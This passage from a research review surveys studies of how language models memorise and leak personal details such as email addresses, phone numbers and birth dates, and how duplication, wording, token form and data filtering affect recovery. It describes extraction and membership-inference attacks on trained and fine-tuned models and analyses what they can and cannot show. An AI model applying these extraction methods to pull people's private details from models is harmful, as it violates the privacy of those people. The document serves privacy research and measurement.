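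A model can easily complete some of these passages without having seen them. To measure how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, common phrases and a few repeated tokens. GPT-Neo had therefore memorised most of the passages it completed.

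Passages that appear more often in the training data are not always more likely to be memorised. In the T5 models, passages with 138 to 158 copies were more likely to be memorised than those with 159 to 196, because many of the less frequent passages were mostly blank space. The largest GPT-Neo model also failed to reproduce some passages that appeared thousands of times, often because it got an unimportant character wrong. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that, at moderate duplication counts, sufficiently large models memorised structurally complex passages less often than simple ones, while small models showed the opposite trend.

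These passages were samples of ordinary training text, so the results do not show which personal attributes are easiest to memorise.

### Different attributes, same number of copies

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled how often personal facts appeared by inserting biographies of invented people into the training data of new models. Each biography gave a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long random identifier, in that order. The researchers randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained "standard" versions without the biographies for comparison.

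Because the number of copies was assigned at random, the biographies with 64 copies are not systematically simpler or more predictable than those with one. All the facts in a biography also have the same number of copies, so if a model recovers a person's email address but not her occupation, the reason cannot be that one fact appeared more often than the other.

Repetition had a strong effect on the results for whole biographies. The table shows how often a model gave a higher probability to a biography from the training data than to one the researchers had left out. Guessing would score 50%.

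| Copies inserted | 1B model trained on the biographies | 8B standard model, never trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 56% | 50% |
| 16 | 70% | 52% |
| 64 | 93% | 49% |
| 256 | 100% | 52% |

A single copy had almost no measurable effect on the 1B model, which had trained on 500 billion tokens. If larger models behave similarly, that could help explain why GPT-4o did poorly on ordinary people's occupations and birth dates, even though many of these facts were online.

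Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models could recover individual facts. In some tests the model generated the missing value, and in others it chose from 10 candidates, or 15 for email addresses. The easiest version gave the model the whole biography except the missing value, while the hardest gave it only the name and the start of a sentence, such as "Dora Sloan is an alumni of".

The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate at just 16 copies when the prompt included most of the biography, but it was much less accurate on the same facts when the prompt included only the name. A fact can therefore be in a model's weights without being easy to retrieve from a name.

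When the models had to generate a value from only the name and nationality, accuracy generally fell for attributes that came later in the biography. Three attributes behaved differently from the rest:

- **Occupation** was unusually hard. Given the name and nationality, the models chose the right occupation from the candidates less than half the time, even at high duplication counts, where they were nearly perfect on the other attributes.
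- **Email addresses** were unusually easy. The models generated them accurately in every version of the test, although they came fifth. They also did well on the multiple-choice version, in which the wrong addresses closely resembled the right one. The 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens chose correctly 86% of the time for highly duplicated biographies.
- **Random identifiers** gave mixed results. The models could pick them from a list, and could generate them after reading the rest of the biography. Given only a name, they produced a generic statement about the person instead.

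The result for occupation might be due to how common each job is in the training data or to the wording of the prompt, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The multiple-choice test picks the candidate the model rates most probable, so a common job such as "politician" has an advantage over "competitive diver". Common birthplaces and universities should have the same advantage, yet the models did well on those. The wording may matter because "Dora is a" can continue in thousands of ways, while "Dora is an alumni of" almost has to be followed by a place of study.

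### The size and order of the training data

A given number of copies has less effect when the model is trained on more text, which Wei and colleagues call dilution. Memorisation increased more slowly with repetition in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Sixteen copies amount to about one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller collection and one per 31 billion in the larger.

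The 8B models memorised more than the 1B models at the same duplication count. Commercial models usually have more parameters than these, which should increase memorisation, but they are also trained on more text, which should reduce it. Llama 3, for instance, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger collection here. The number of copies needed for memorisation in these experiments therefore can't be applied directly to a commercial model.

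Even when two facts have the same number of copies in the training data, a model can remember one better just because it appeared later. When the researchers inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished 1B model had not retained them. It memorised more when they inserted the copies in the last quarter than when they spread them throughout training.

### What a model gets right without seeing the text

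To separate memorised answers from guesses, researchers can give the same test to a model that has never seen the text.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with German hospital letters in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on most of a set of 26,306 letters written between 1996 and 2014. The model learned to write a patient's follow-up plan from the rest of the letter. The researchers masked personal details in the plans, so the model saw these details only in its input.

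They then prompted the original "base" model and the fine-tuned one with the 50 tokens before each personal detail and checked whether the most probable continuation contained it. They ran a similar test on invented financial documents. The table gives counts of correct details rather than recovery rates because the totals for each type are not available.

| Type of detail | Hospital letters: base | Hospital letters: fine-tuned | Financial documents: base | Financial documents: fine-tuned |
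|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | 1 | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Dates | 1,339 | 1,342 | – | – |
| Post codes | 775 | 30 | – | – |
| Addresses | 33 | 2 | 577 | 990 |
| Email addresses | – | – | 2,176 | 2,695 |
| Companies | – | – | 3,092 | 2,892 |

The fine-tuned model got over a thousand dates from the hospital letters right, but only one name. The base model, which had never seen the letters, got only three fewer dates right, so the high date count is little evidence of memorisation.

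Dates can be easy to get right because letters repeat them. In one sample letter, with its details replaced by invented ones, the doctors set a follow-up appointment for "Freitag, 17.05.05". The next sentence says that they will discuss the case on the same date. A model that sees the first mention only has to copy it, so this part of the test measures copying more than extraction. The dates also include those of operations and appointments, so the result is weak evidence about dates of birth.

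The post codes are another kind of easy answer. The base model's 775 correct answers included only 19 different post codes, presumably common ones in and around Munich, where the hospital is. Fine-tuning reduced the correct answers to 30. Szep and colleagues suggest that it replaced some of the model's general guesses with the particular style of the letters.

In the financial documents, the base model also had a high success rate, getting 10.0% of all the details right, compared with 11.3% after fine-tuning. The documents contained placeholder values such as "John Doe" and "janedoe@mail.com", which a model can guess easily. After fine-tuning, the model got more names right than any other kind of detail, followed by companies, email addresses and addresses. Compared with the base model, it got 519 more email addresses, 413 more addresses and 199 more names right, but 200 fewer companies.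 Companies therefore ranked second by number of correct answers, although the comparison gives no sign that fine-tuning made the model better at recovering them.

The basic calculation is

memorised share ≈ accuracy after training − accuracy before training

but it has two weaknesses. First, the totals can hide changes in both directions. The number of different dates the model got right in the hospital letters fell from 1,114 to 1,076, so the two models did not get exactly the same ones right. The fine-tuned model may have memorised more than three dates while losing some of its earlier guesses. Comparing each detail separately avoids this problem. Lukas and colleagues did so by excluding the cases that a model got right before training.

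Second, training can improve a model's guesses. A model trained on thousands of hospital letters may learn that follow-up appointments are usually a week or two after discharge, and could then predict dates in letters it has never seen. The best way to measure this improvement is to test the model on similar text left out of training, such as the biographies with zero copies in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Their models gave those biographies a higher probability than the standard models did, which shows that the extra training had taught them the style and general patterns of biographies as well as particular facts. Even the standard models sometimes guessed an invented person's nationality from the name alone.

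### Is frequency a poor predictor?

Szep and colleagues also argue that repetition is a poor predictor of memorisation. They compared how often each name in the hospital letters appeared in the training data with how often the fine-tuned model produced it. A straight line fitted to the results explained 23.7% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.49). On that line, a name with 100 more mentions was produced only about five more times.

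The result is weaker evidence against frequency than it seems, because many of the model's outputs may not have been memorised. The researchers gave the model a name's initial and counted any name from the data set as a success, even if it belonged in a different letter. By this measure, the base model, which had never seen the letters, produced 9,638 names, while the fine-tuned model used in the analysis produced 6,995. Many of these outputs could be common German names. If so, the analysis partly measures how often names appeared in the model's original training data, not the effect of repeating them in the letters.

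The straight line also poorly matches the pattern Carlini and colleagues found, in which each tenfold increase in copies has a similar effect. If that pattern holds here, a straight line will underestimate how closely repetition and memorisation are related. The analysis also used a single training run, but the number of names produced varied from 6,995 to 13,307 across five runs.

The names at the top of the letters are better evidence that frequent repetition is not always enough for a model to memorise a detail. They were among the most frequent details in the data, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers increased the learning rate about tenfold. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Szep and colleagues suggest that the model did not memorise the names at the lower rate because the headers did not help it write follow-up plans, but they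 did not test this explanation directly.

### The same fact in different words

A model may memorise a sentence perfectly without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and a place of work that depended on the employer. A model could therefore answer most questions about a person only by learning about that person.

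They trained small models on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they asked about the other half. The results for one of the models depended heavily on how the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
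| Five wordings, with the facts in different orders | 96.6% |

More repetition didn't solve the problem. Even a larger model trained 1,350 times on one biography per person got nearly all the questions wrong. Another experiment suggests that the type of training also matters. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

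With a single biography, the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about birth dates but only about 5% of the others, on average. Birth date should have been the hardest attribute to guess, because it had 67,200 possible values, far more than any other, but it always came straight after the person's name.

To find out why this helped, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal state as it read a biography. Just after the name, a simple classifier applied to that state could predict the employer with only around 2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level until the word just before the employer's name, when it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding facts, such as a birth date and a university, rather than from the name. A question that contained only the name therefore gave it too little information to predict the employer.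 With varied biographies, the classifier could predict all six facts from the name onwards.

This may also explain why accuracy fell for later attributes in the biographies by Wei and colleagues. In both experiments, two facts could appear equally often but differ in how easily a name led to them. The same could happen with real text. A local news story might begin "Hannah Tattersall, 34, a dental nurse" and not mention her university until several paragraphs later.

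Wording made less difference in the tests by Wei and colleagues, perhaps because their prompts, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's questions, reused phrases from the biographies. When Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with paraphrases, the 8B model scored 89% instead of 100% on the easiest multiple-choice test, but at high duplication counts it did better when given only a name. The 1B model trained on paraphrases could not generate the facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, also treats varied wording as necessary for learning facts and not just sentences.

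These findings suggest that measures of how often a fact appears should also account for how varied its wording is. A model may learn someone's job less reliably from forty copies of the same staff page than from five articles that describe the job in different ways. Jobs and cities appear in many kinds of sentence, while a telephone number usually appears after a label such as "Tel." or "Call". That could make jobs easier to recover from a name than telephone numbers, even when both appear equally often. None of these experiments tested this difference between attributes directly.

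Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, helped the model answer more questions about others who had only one biography. Attribute frequency could therefore matter in itself, because frequent and varied statements about celebrities' birthplaces might teach a model to connect birthplaces with names, and so help it learn an ordinary person's birthplace. But the experiment varied all six attributes together, so it does not show that writing more about one attribute makes that attribute easier to recover.

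### The kind of text a detail appears in

Different attributes appear in different kinds of text, and models do not memorise every kind equally well. For *PANORAMA*, Selvam and Ghosh (2025) created 384,789 texts, including social media posts, reviews and online advertisements, about 9,674 invented people. The advertisements contained telephone numbers and email addresses more often than the social media posts did. Passport numbers, blood types and parents' names were rare in all of them, as they would be on the public web.

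The researchers trained Mistral 7B on a subset of these texts, repeating each one 1, 5, 10 or 25 times. They then gave the model the beginning of a text and compared its continuation with the original. They counted a continuation as a match if it scored at least 0.8 on a measure of shared words in the same order, where 1 means identical.

| Kind of text | 1 time | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
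| Blog and news comments | 8% | 44% | 56% | 56% |
| Social media posts | 12% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Reviews | 16% | 40% | 44% | 52% |
| Forum posts | 4% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| Advertisements | 4% | 36% | 44% | 68% |
| All five | 8.8% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 51.2% |

Repetition increased the match rate for every kind of text, but by different amounts. The rate rose by 64 percentage points for advertisements and by 16 for social media posts. The rates for individual kinds are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is based on 25 texts. If so, the 95% confidence intervals at 25 repetitions are about 48% to 83% for advertisements and 14% to 48% for social media posts. That difference is probably real, but most of the smaller differences between kinds could be due to chance.

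Models might therefore recover telephone numbers more reliably because the numbers appear in a kind of text that models memorise well. The match rate does not show whether they do, because it measures the whole continuation. A model could reproduce 19 out of 20 words in an advertisement, get the telephone number wrong and still score 0.95. Selvam and Ghosh do not report how often the model reproduced each attribute.

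### What developers remove from the training data

Developers can change attribute frequency by removing personal details before training. The filters in documented data sets mostly target details with a recognisable format:

- *Dolma* (2024), a collection of three trillion tokens, has filters for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Its developers replaced them with placeholders on pages with up to five such details and deleted pages with six or more.
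- *WanJuan-CC* (2024), a collection of English web pages, has a broader filter. It also masks passport and identity card numbers, bank account numbers, GPS locations and physical addresses.
- *KLUE* (2021), a Korean project, replaced 16 types of personal information in its training text, all of which a program could find by their format.

A program can find an email address by looking for characters on either side of an @ sign, but no such pattern identifies a religion, an illness or an occupation. These filters therefore make contact details and official numbers less frequent but leave most descriptions of people in place. The filters also differ. Training on Dolma could expose a model to street addresses that the WanJuan-CC filter would have masked, so the two data sets could produce different rankings of attributes.

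It is hard to tell how much the filters change the frequencies. The filter found between one and five of the targeted details in only 0.02% of the web pages that make up much of Dolma, and more than five in 0.001%. Contact details may have been rare in those pages, or the filter's patterns may have missed many of them. Counts of the details that remain are uncertain for the same reason. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured how often personal information appears in ten training collections, but only for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, because their formats are relatively standardised.

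Removing duplicate text can also affect some attributes more than others. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained with and without repeated passages. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained without exact repeats memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on everything. This kind of filter removes a company's contact details if they appear in the same footer on hundreds of pages, but it doesn't remove a celebrity's birthplace from hundreds of differently worded articles. A model is also most likely to learn the birthplace from that kind of varied text.

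## How does the form of a detail affect its recovery?

The form of a detail matters most when a model has to guess it. A model with no information about Hannah Tattersall will get her sex right half the time, but it has almost no chance of producing her telephone number. If the model has memorised the number, the number's length matters much less. Details with nearly the same form have very different recovery rates in tests on real models.

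How reliably a model recovers a detail depends partly on how many possible values the detail has, how many tokens it takes, and whether the model can build it from something it already has, such as the person's name.

### Counting the alternatives

Researchers measure the number of alternatives in bits. If n values are equally likely, identifying one of them takes

log₂(n)

bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of alternatives.

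| Value | Equally likely alternatives | Bits | Chance that one guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, with two values | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Age, from 19 to 75 | 57 | 5.8 | 1 in 57 |
| Birth date within a known year | 365 | 8.5 | 1 in 365 |
| Birth date within 80 years | 29,220 | 14.8 | 1 in 29,220 |
| Ten random digits | 10,000,000,000 | 33.2 | 1 in 10 billion |

Real values are rarely equally likely. A value with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to specify, so on a forum where 93% of users are men, "male" takes 0.1 bits and "female" takes 3.8. This imbalance is also why recovery rates need to be corrected for chance.

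Clues reduce the number of bits still needed to identify a detail. Hannah's remark about sitting her GCSEs in the summer of the Beijing Olympics narrows her birth date to about 365 days, which removes 6.3 of the 14.8 bits. If she also mentions a birthday in June, 30 dates remain, which leaves 4.9 bits. Telephone numbers are harder to narrow down, because someone who knows the first three digits of a ten-digit number still has ten million numbers to choose from.

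The number of bits in a value measures how hard it is to guess, which can differ from how hard it is to remember. Birth dates were the easiest attribute to recover from Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, even though they had more possible values than any other attribute.

### Counting the tokens

Each token in a detail gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If the model gets each token right 95% of the time, regardless of the others, it gets all n tokens right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for one token, 60% for ten and 19% for 32.

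*EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) measured the length of 56 kinds of detail in a collection of invented texts, counted in the Pythia models' tokens. The median length was one token for sex, five for a date of birth, seven for a telephone number, ten for an email address and 24 for a Bitcoin address. A model with a 95% chance of getting each token right should therefore reproduce about 70% of telephone numbers and 60% of email addresses.

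The rule fails for memorised strings because the tokens are not independent. A model that has memorised a telephone number may assign a low probability to the first digits but, given those digits, predict the rest with near certainty. If the first token has a probability of 0.3 and the other nine have 0.99 each, the whole number has a probability of about 0.27.

Average accuracy per token can be a poor guide to how often a model reproduces whole strings. Suppose a model has memorised 20 of 100 ten-token strings perfectly, and gets each token of the other 80 right only 10% of the time. Its average accuracy per token is 28%. If every token independently had a 28% chance of being right, the model would reproduce about three strings in a million, rather than 20 in 100.

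In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave Pythia-6.9B up to 80 tokens of a training document and checked whether its most probable continuation contained the detail that came next. An IP address usually consists of four numbers separated by dots. The model got the first number right in 32.3% of cases, the second in 31.5%, the third in 24.4% and the fourth in 19.7%. If these successes were independent, it would have gotten 0.5% of the complete addresses right. It got 14.2% right, about 29 times as many.

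### Email addresses, IP addresses and telephone numbers

The full test covered 483 details that the researchers had checked by hand, and Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the researchers' estimate of how many such details the models' training data contains.

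| Kind of detail | Reproduced by Pythia-6.9B | Rate | Number in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 42 of 214 | 19.6% | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 18 of 127 | 14.2% | 4.4 million |
| US and Canadian telephone numbers | 2 of 61 | 3.3% | 278,000 |
| The same with the country code +1 | 4 of 81 | 4.9% | 29,000 |

The gap in recovery rate between email addresses and telephone numbers is too large to be chance. The 95% interval is about 2% to 9% for the two kinds of telephone number combined, compared with 15% to 25% for email addresses.

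Neither the number of possible values nor the number of tokens explains this ranking. An IPv4 address has about 4.3 billion possible values, or 32 bits, and a ten-digit telephone number would have 33.2 bits if its digits were random. IP addresses and telephone numbers also both had a median of seven tokens in the texts that Satvaty and colleagues measured. Yet Pythia-6.9B reproduced IP addresses about three times as often as telephone numbers. It reproduced email addresses most often, although they were longer than either.

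The frequency of each kind of detail fits the ranking better, since email addresses are the most common of these details in the training data and telephone numbers are the rarest. Repetition may also matter, because software manuals repeat a few IP addresses, such as 192.168.1.1, and a model could learn those without learning anything about a person. Subramani and colleagues did not test details from outside the training data, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 66 successes were guesses.

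The model sometimes recovered only part of a telephone number. It got the area code right for 12 of the 61 numbers without a country code, but the remaining seven digits for only two. The text before a number often suggests its area code, which can reveal roughly where someone lives. A nearly correct number can also help an attacker. Someone who knows that exactly one of ten digits is wrong, but not which one, has only 90 numbers to try.

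### Building a value from a name

A long email address can still be easy to guess. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used test set of 3,333 people whose addresses appear in the emails of Enron, a former energy company. The addresses had only 404 different domains (the part after the @ sign), and the 30 most common covered almost 45% of the people. The part before the @ sign often followed one of a few patterns, such as an initial and a surname.

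Suppose a model has Hannah's name, and her email address follows one of eight name-based patterns at one of 30 domains. There are 240 possible addresses, which is 7.9 bits of uncertainty if they are equally likely. An address made of eight random letters at a known domain would have 37.6 bits. An address built from a name can therefore be easier to guess than a birth date, even though the address has twice as many tokens.

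In any test where the attacker first sees some examples, the model can copy the domain from them if the people being tested share it. Nakka and colleagues therefore reduced the test set to 372 people, each with a different domain.

A model can build dates from context too, as the base model did with the hospital letters in the study by Szep and colleagues.

A model can also build the wrong value. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2 7B gave for the next token. It recovered 27% of the prompts exactly. It often got the sentence structure right but had trouble with proper names. One prompt mentioned John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and its publication in 1937. The second model returned J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and 1951. Salinger's novel did come out in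 1951, so the model had probably filled in the date from what it had learned about that book.

### Is a completed email address a memorised one?

Luo and colleagues tested how often models could complete a person's email address or telephone number in 32 languages. Some prompts gave only the person's name, while others also gave the other contact detail. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, produced the correct email address for 172 of about 290,000 prompts (0.06%) and the correct telephone number for 12 (0.004%). All 12 correct telephone numbers were in Russian, and in each case the email address in the prompt already contained the digits.

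The researchers argue that the model had built most of the 172 email addresses instead of reproducing memorized ones. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was usually almost identical to the name. In languages with non-Latin scripts, the model succeeded only when the prompt gave the name in Latin letters.

Luo and colleagues' overlap score for an email address averages the scores of its two parts, weighted by length. For hannah.tattersall@gmail.com, a prompt with Hannah's full name contains all 16 letters of the part before the @. If the prompt also contains the word "email", it shares four of the five letters of "gmail", which makes the score 20/21, or 0.95. With English prompts, many of the average scores for successful completions were 0.94 or 0.95, as expected from this calculation. English prompts also produced more correct addresses than prompts in the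 person's own language, and a larger share of them were at Gmail. Luo and colleagues suggest that "mail" in the prompt may have made the model more likely to produce "gmail".

The best evidence for their argument comes from 16,826 further cases whose contact details were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model completed these unseen details about as often as those it had been trained on. If it had been retrieving memorised addresses, it should have done clearly better on the details it had seen.

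Someone who thinks models memorise contact details could object that the overlap rule excludes some real memorisation. If Hannah's Gmail address appeared on 500 web pages, a model might well have memorised it, but the rule would discard it because it is also easy to guess. Requiring low overlap is reasonable for proving that a particular detail was memorised, but it gives only a lower bound on how much a model has memorised. The test on unseen details partly answers this objection, since it suggests that most of the completions were guesses, but it can't rule out a few memorised addresses among them.

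In rare cases, models also recover details that overlap does not explain. Given the original text as the prompt, mGPT3-13B reproduced a Belarusian email address that had no overlap with the prompt and an English telephone number with an overlap of only 0.20. Half of its 118 successes with telephone numbers were in French, for which the training data contains many near-identical numbers.

The results may also not apply to other models and data. Luo and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, accepted only the most probable answer, and did not study fine-tuning. They recovered 1.08% of email addresses after the original text, far below the 19.6% that Subramani and colleagues found for Pythia-6.9B. Part of the difference may come from sampling. Subramani and colleagues sampled from every occurrence of a detail, so an address that appeared 1,000 times had 1,000 chances of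 being included. Their sample therefore overrepresents repeated details, which a model is most likely to have memorised.

If a language model correctly guesses Hannah's email address, this adds little to the privacy risk, because anyone who knows her name could try the same address without a model. Still, it may not matter to Hannah whether the model remembered the address or guessed it, because a message sent there will reach her either way.

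An attacker who does not care whose details they get may obtain more real telephone numbers than email addresses. When Luo and colleagues asked mGPT3-13B for lists of contact details without naming anyone, it produced 2,074 real telephone numbers and 140 real email addresses. But the model had generated far more telephone numbers, and only about 0.3% of each kind were real. Random digits in the right format sometimes match a real number by chance, so the 2,074 matches are weak evidence of memorisation.

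### City, email address and date of birth

Email addresses test memorisation better when a model can't easily build them from a name. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, added random letters and digits to many of the email addresses in their training data. One invented patient, Tonya Ramos, has an address that starts with "tonya" and six random letters, which alone take 28.2 bits to specify.

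The researchers started with real medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned them to invented people. A language model then extended each question into a conversation, for example by drafting an email to the person's doctor. These conversations contained details such as a city, an email address and a date of birth. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the conversations and tried to recover each person's details.

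The table shows how often the correct value was among 25 guesses. In the last row, the attacker had the training text that came before the missing detail, with other personal details removed.

| Model and information given | City, medical | Email, medical | Birth date, medical | City, legal | Email, legal | Birth date, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, name only | 7.1% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
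| Fine-tuned model, name only | 9.2% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 30.4% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, name and summary of the problem | 9.1% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 25.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, original text with details removed | 12.7% | 19.2% | 1.0% | 26.6% | 18.4% | 0.9% |

Birth dates are by far the hardest to recover, at 1% or less in every row, although a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 1.5% on the medical data with the original text. Twenty-five random guesses spread over 80 years would be right 0.09% of the time, so the 0.1% for the medical data with only a name, which appears to represent one person in about a thousand, is no better than chance.

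Frequency is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the legal data, three kinds of task used the person's email address and three used the date of birth, although the number of conversations using each may have differed.

The models also made poor use of people's ages. In another version of the medical test, the attacker knew the person's age, sex, race and build, and the correct birth date was among 25 guesses in 0.7% of cases. Someone who knew the right year could pick 25 of its 365 days at random and succeed 6.8% of the time. The model may have guessed dates in the wrong year because it assumed too early a date for the conversation. The published example is a 31-year-old born in June 1994, so her age is correct only from June 2025 to June 2026.

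Most of the success with cities in the legal data came from guesses the original model could make before fine-tuning. Many of the invented people lived in the same few cities, and the original model included the right one among its guesses in 26.5% of cases. Fine-tuning added about 4 points. The researchers had excluded New York and Los Angeles because the original model suggested them for almost everyone.

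Email addresses are better evidence of memorisation. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the rate at which the model recovered them from a name alone, even though random characters made many of them hard to guess. But the original model recovered 6.6% of the addresses in the medical data, so some were guessable, and fine-tuning may have taught the model which domains and patterns were common. The researchers do not report the same test on people left out of the training data, or say how many of the recovered addresses contained random characters.

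Extra information about the person helped less than the table suggests. In one version of the test, the prompt had the format of the medical conversations but described a generic complaint, such as a headache, instead of the person's real problem. The model still recovered about 20% of the email addresses, as many as with the person's own text. For email addresses, the prompt's resemblance to the training data therefore seems to have mattered more than the facts about the person. For birth dates, however, the rate was 0% with the generic text and 1% with the person's own.

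The ranking of attributes also depended on how the attacker searched for answers. The usual method, beam search, keeps only the most probable partial answers at each step, so it can discard a correct value that starts with an unlikely token. Furukawa and Oprea used a method that keeps more of these unlikely beginnings. For cities and birth dates, it then ranks the complete values much as Staufer's WikiMem test does, but subtracts the score from a general prompt instead of the scores for similar names. In the legal data, when the attacker had only a name, the new method raised the rate for cities from 6.7% to 30.4% and the rate for email addresses only from 10.6% to 12.7%, so cities moved above email addresses in the ranking.

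Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's problem and five guesses, fine-tuning did not increase the recovery of email addresses from the 3B version of Qwen2.5, but it raised recovery by 4.8 percentage points for the 7B version and 13.8 for the 14B version. Recovery of birth dates from the 14B version rose by only 1.5 points, even with 50 guesses. When the attacker had only a name and 25 guesses, fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, raised the recovery of email addresses from 5.0% to 12.3%. The researchers did not test the recovery of birth dates from Gemini.

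The form of a detail also affects how easily a developer can remove it before training. Furukawa and Oprea ran Microsoft Presidio, a common tool for masking personal details, on both data sets. It masked every email address but only 62% of locations. It also masked every date, but only 13% of the items it labelled as dates or times were correct, because it mistook other numbers, such as medication doses, for dates.

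### Recognising a value from the training data

Satvaty and colleagues compared a wider range of attributes, but they tested whether an attacker could recognise a value, not whether a model could produce it. They trained Pythia models on invented texts full of personal details. For each detail, they made a second version of the sentence with a different value of the same kind. They then used several methods to judge, from the models' probabilities, which values had been in the training data.

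The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen true value above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the best method's score for selected attributes after Pythia-6.9B had seen the texts once.

| Attribute | Median tokens | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 4 | 70.0% |
| City | 3 | 69.1% |
| Web address | 10 | 65.4% |
| Sex | 1 | 64.9% |
| First name | 2 | 64.4% |
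| Email address | 10 | 62.8% |
| Age | 2 | 60.4% |
| Date of birth | 5 | 58.5% |
| Telephone number | 7 | 57.7% |
| Job title | 4 | 56.0% |
| Social security number | 5 | 54.3% |
| Ethereum (cryptocurrency) address | 27 | 52.2% |

Satvaty and colleagues describe attributes with few possible values, such as sex, as the most vulnerable. Their results support this only weakly. Sex ranks 12th of the 56 attributes, below web addresses and postal codes. Across the attributes, the correlation between the number of different values and the score was −0.15, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

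The length of a value had no consistent effect either. For most models, it was unrelated to how often the attack succeeded. For the two largest models, length had a weak positive correlation with success (0.26), but only after they had been trained on the texts four times.

Length can correlate positively with how easily an attacker recognises a detail, even though longer details are harder for a model to produce. A model producing a ten-token email address has to get every token right. An attacker can recognise the address by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than other addresses, and each extra token can add evidence.

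Job titles suggest that form doesn't fully explain how well a detail is recovered. They are short and consist of ordinary words, but they scored lower than telephone numbers in this test. Occupation was also unusually hard to recover in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, where the models accurately generated much longer email addresses.

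## Why do results for ethnicity and financial details vary so much?

"Ethnicity" and "financial details" each cover several attributes, and models recover some of them far better than others. A surname may suggest that someone is Hispanic, but it gives no information about their bank balance. Results also depend on which groups a study includes and on whether it counts a model's refusal to guess as a wrong answer. Large tests on American voters show these effects for ethnicity, but there is much less evidence on finances.

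### What the two labels cover

Suppose Hannah Tattersall's grandparents moved to Leeds from Jamaica. Her *race*, a broad category based mainly on descent and appearance, is Black. Her *ethnicity*, a group with a shared ancestry, culture, language or religion, is Black Caribbean. Her ancestry is Jamaican, and her nationality is British. A model that sees only her name would probably guess she is White, since most people called Tattersall are.

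Studies define ethnic categories differently. Kaneko and colleagues follow the US Census Bureau, which asks about race and Hispanic origin (roots in a Spanish-speaking culture) in separate questions, so one person can be both White and Hispanic. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) treats White, Black, Hispanic and Asian as alternatives, so only one can be right for each person. The Census Bureau also counts people of Middle Eastern origin as White, while *Who Gets Counted?* treats "Middle Eastern" as no answer.

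Financial details are even more varied. They include income, net worth (what someone owns minus what they owe), individual debts and account numbers.

| Kind of detail | Possible values | Typical clues |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 to 9 categories in these studies | Name, neighbourhood, photographs |
| Hispanic origin | 2 | Name, language, family history |
| Ethnic group or ancestry | From a handful to hundreds | Surname, language, religion |
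| Nationality | About 200 countries | Language, birthplace, visa questions |
| Income band | 4 to 16 bands in these studies | Job, education, spending |
| Net worth | Any amount | Home, investments, debts |
| A particular debt | Any amount | Talk of loans or repayments |
| Eight-digit account number | 100 million | Almost none |

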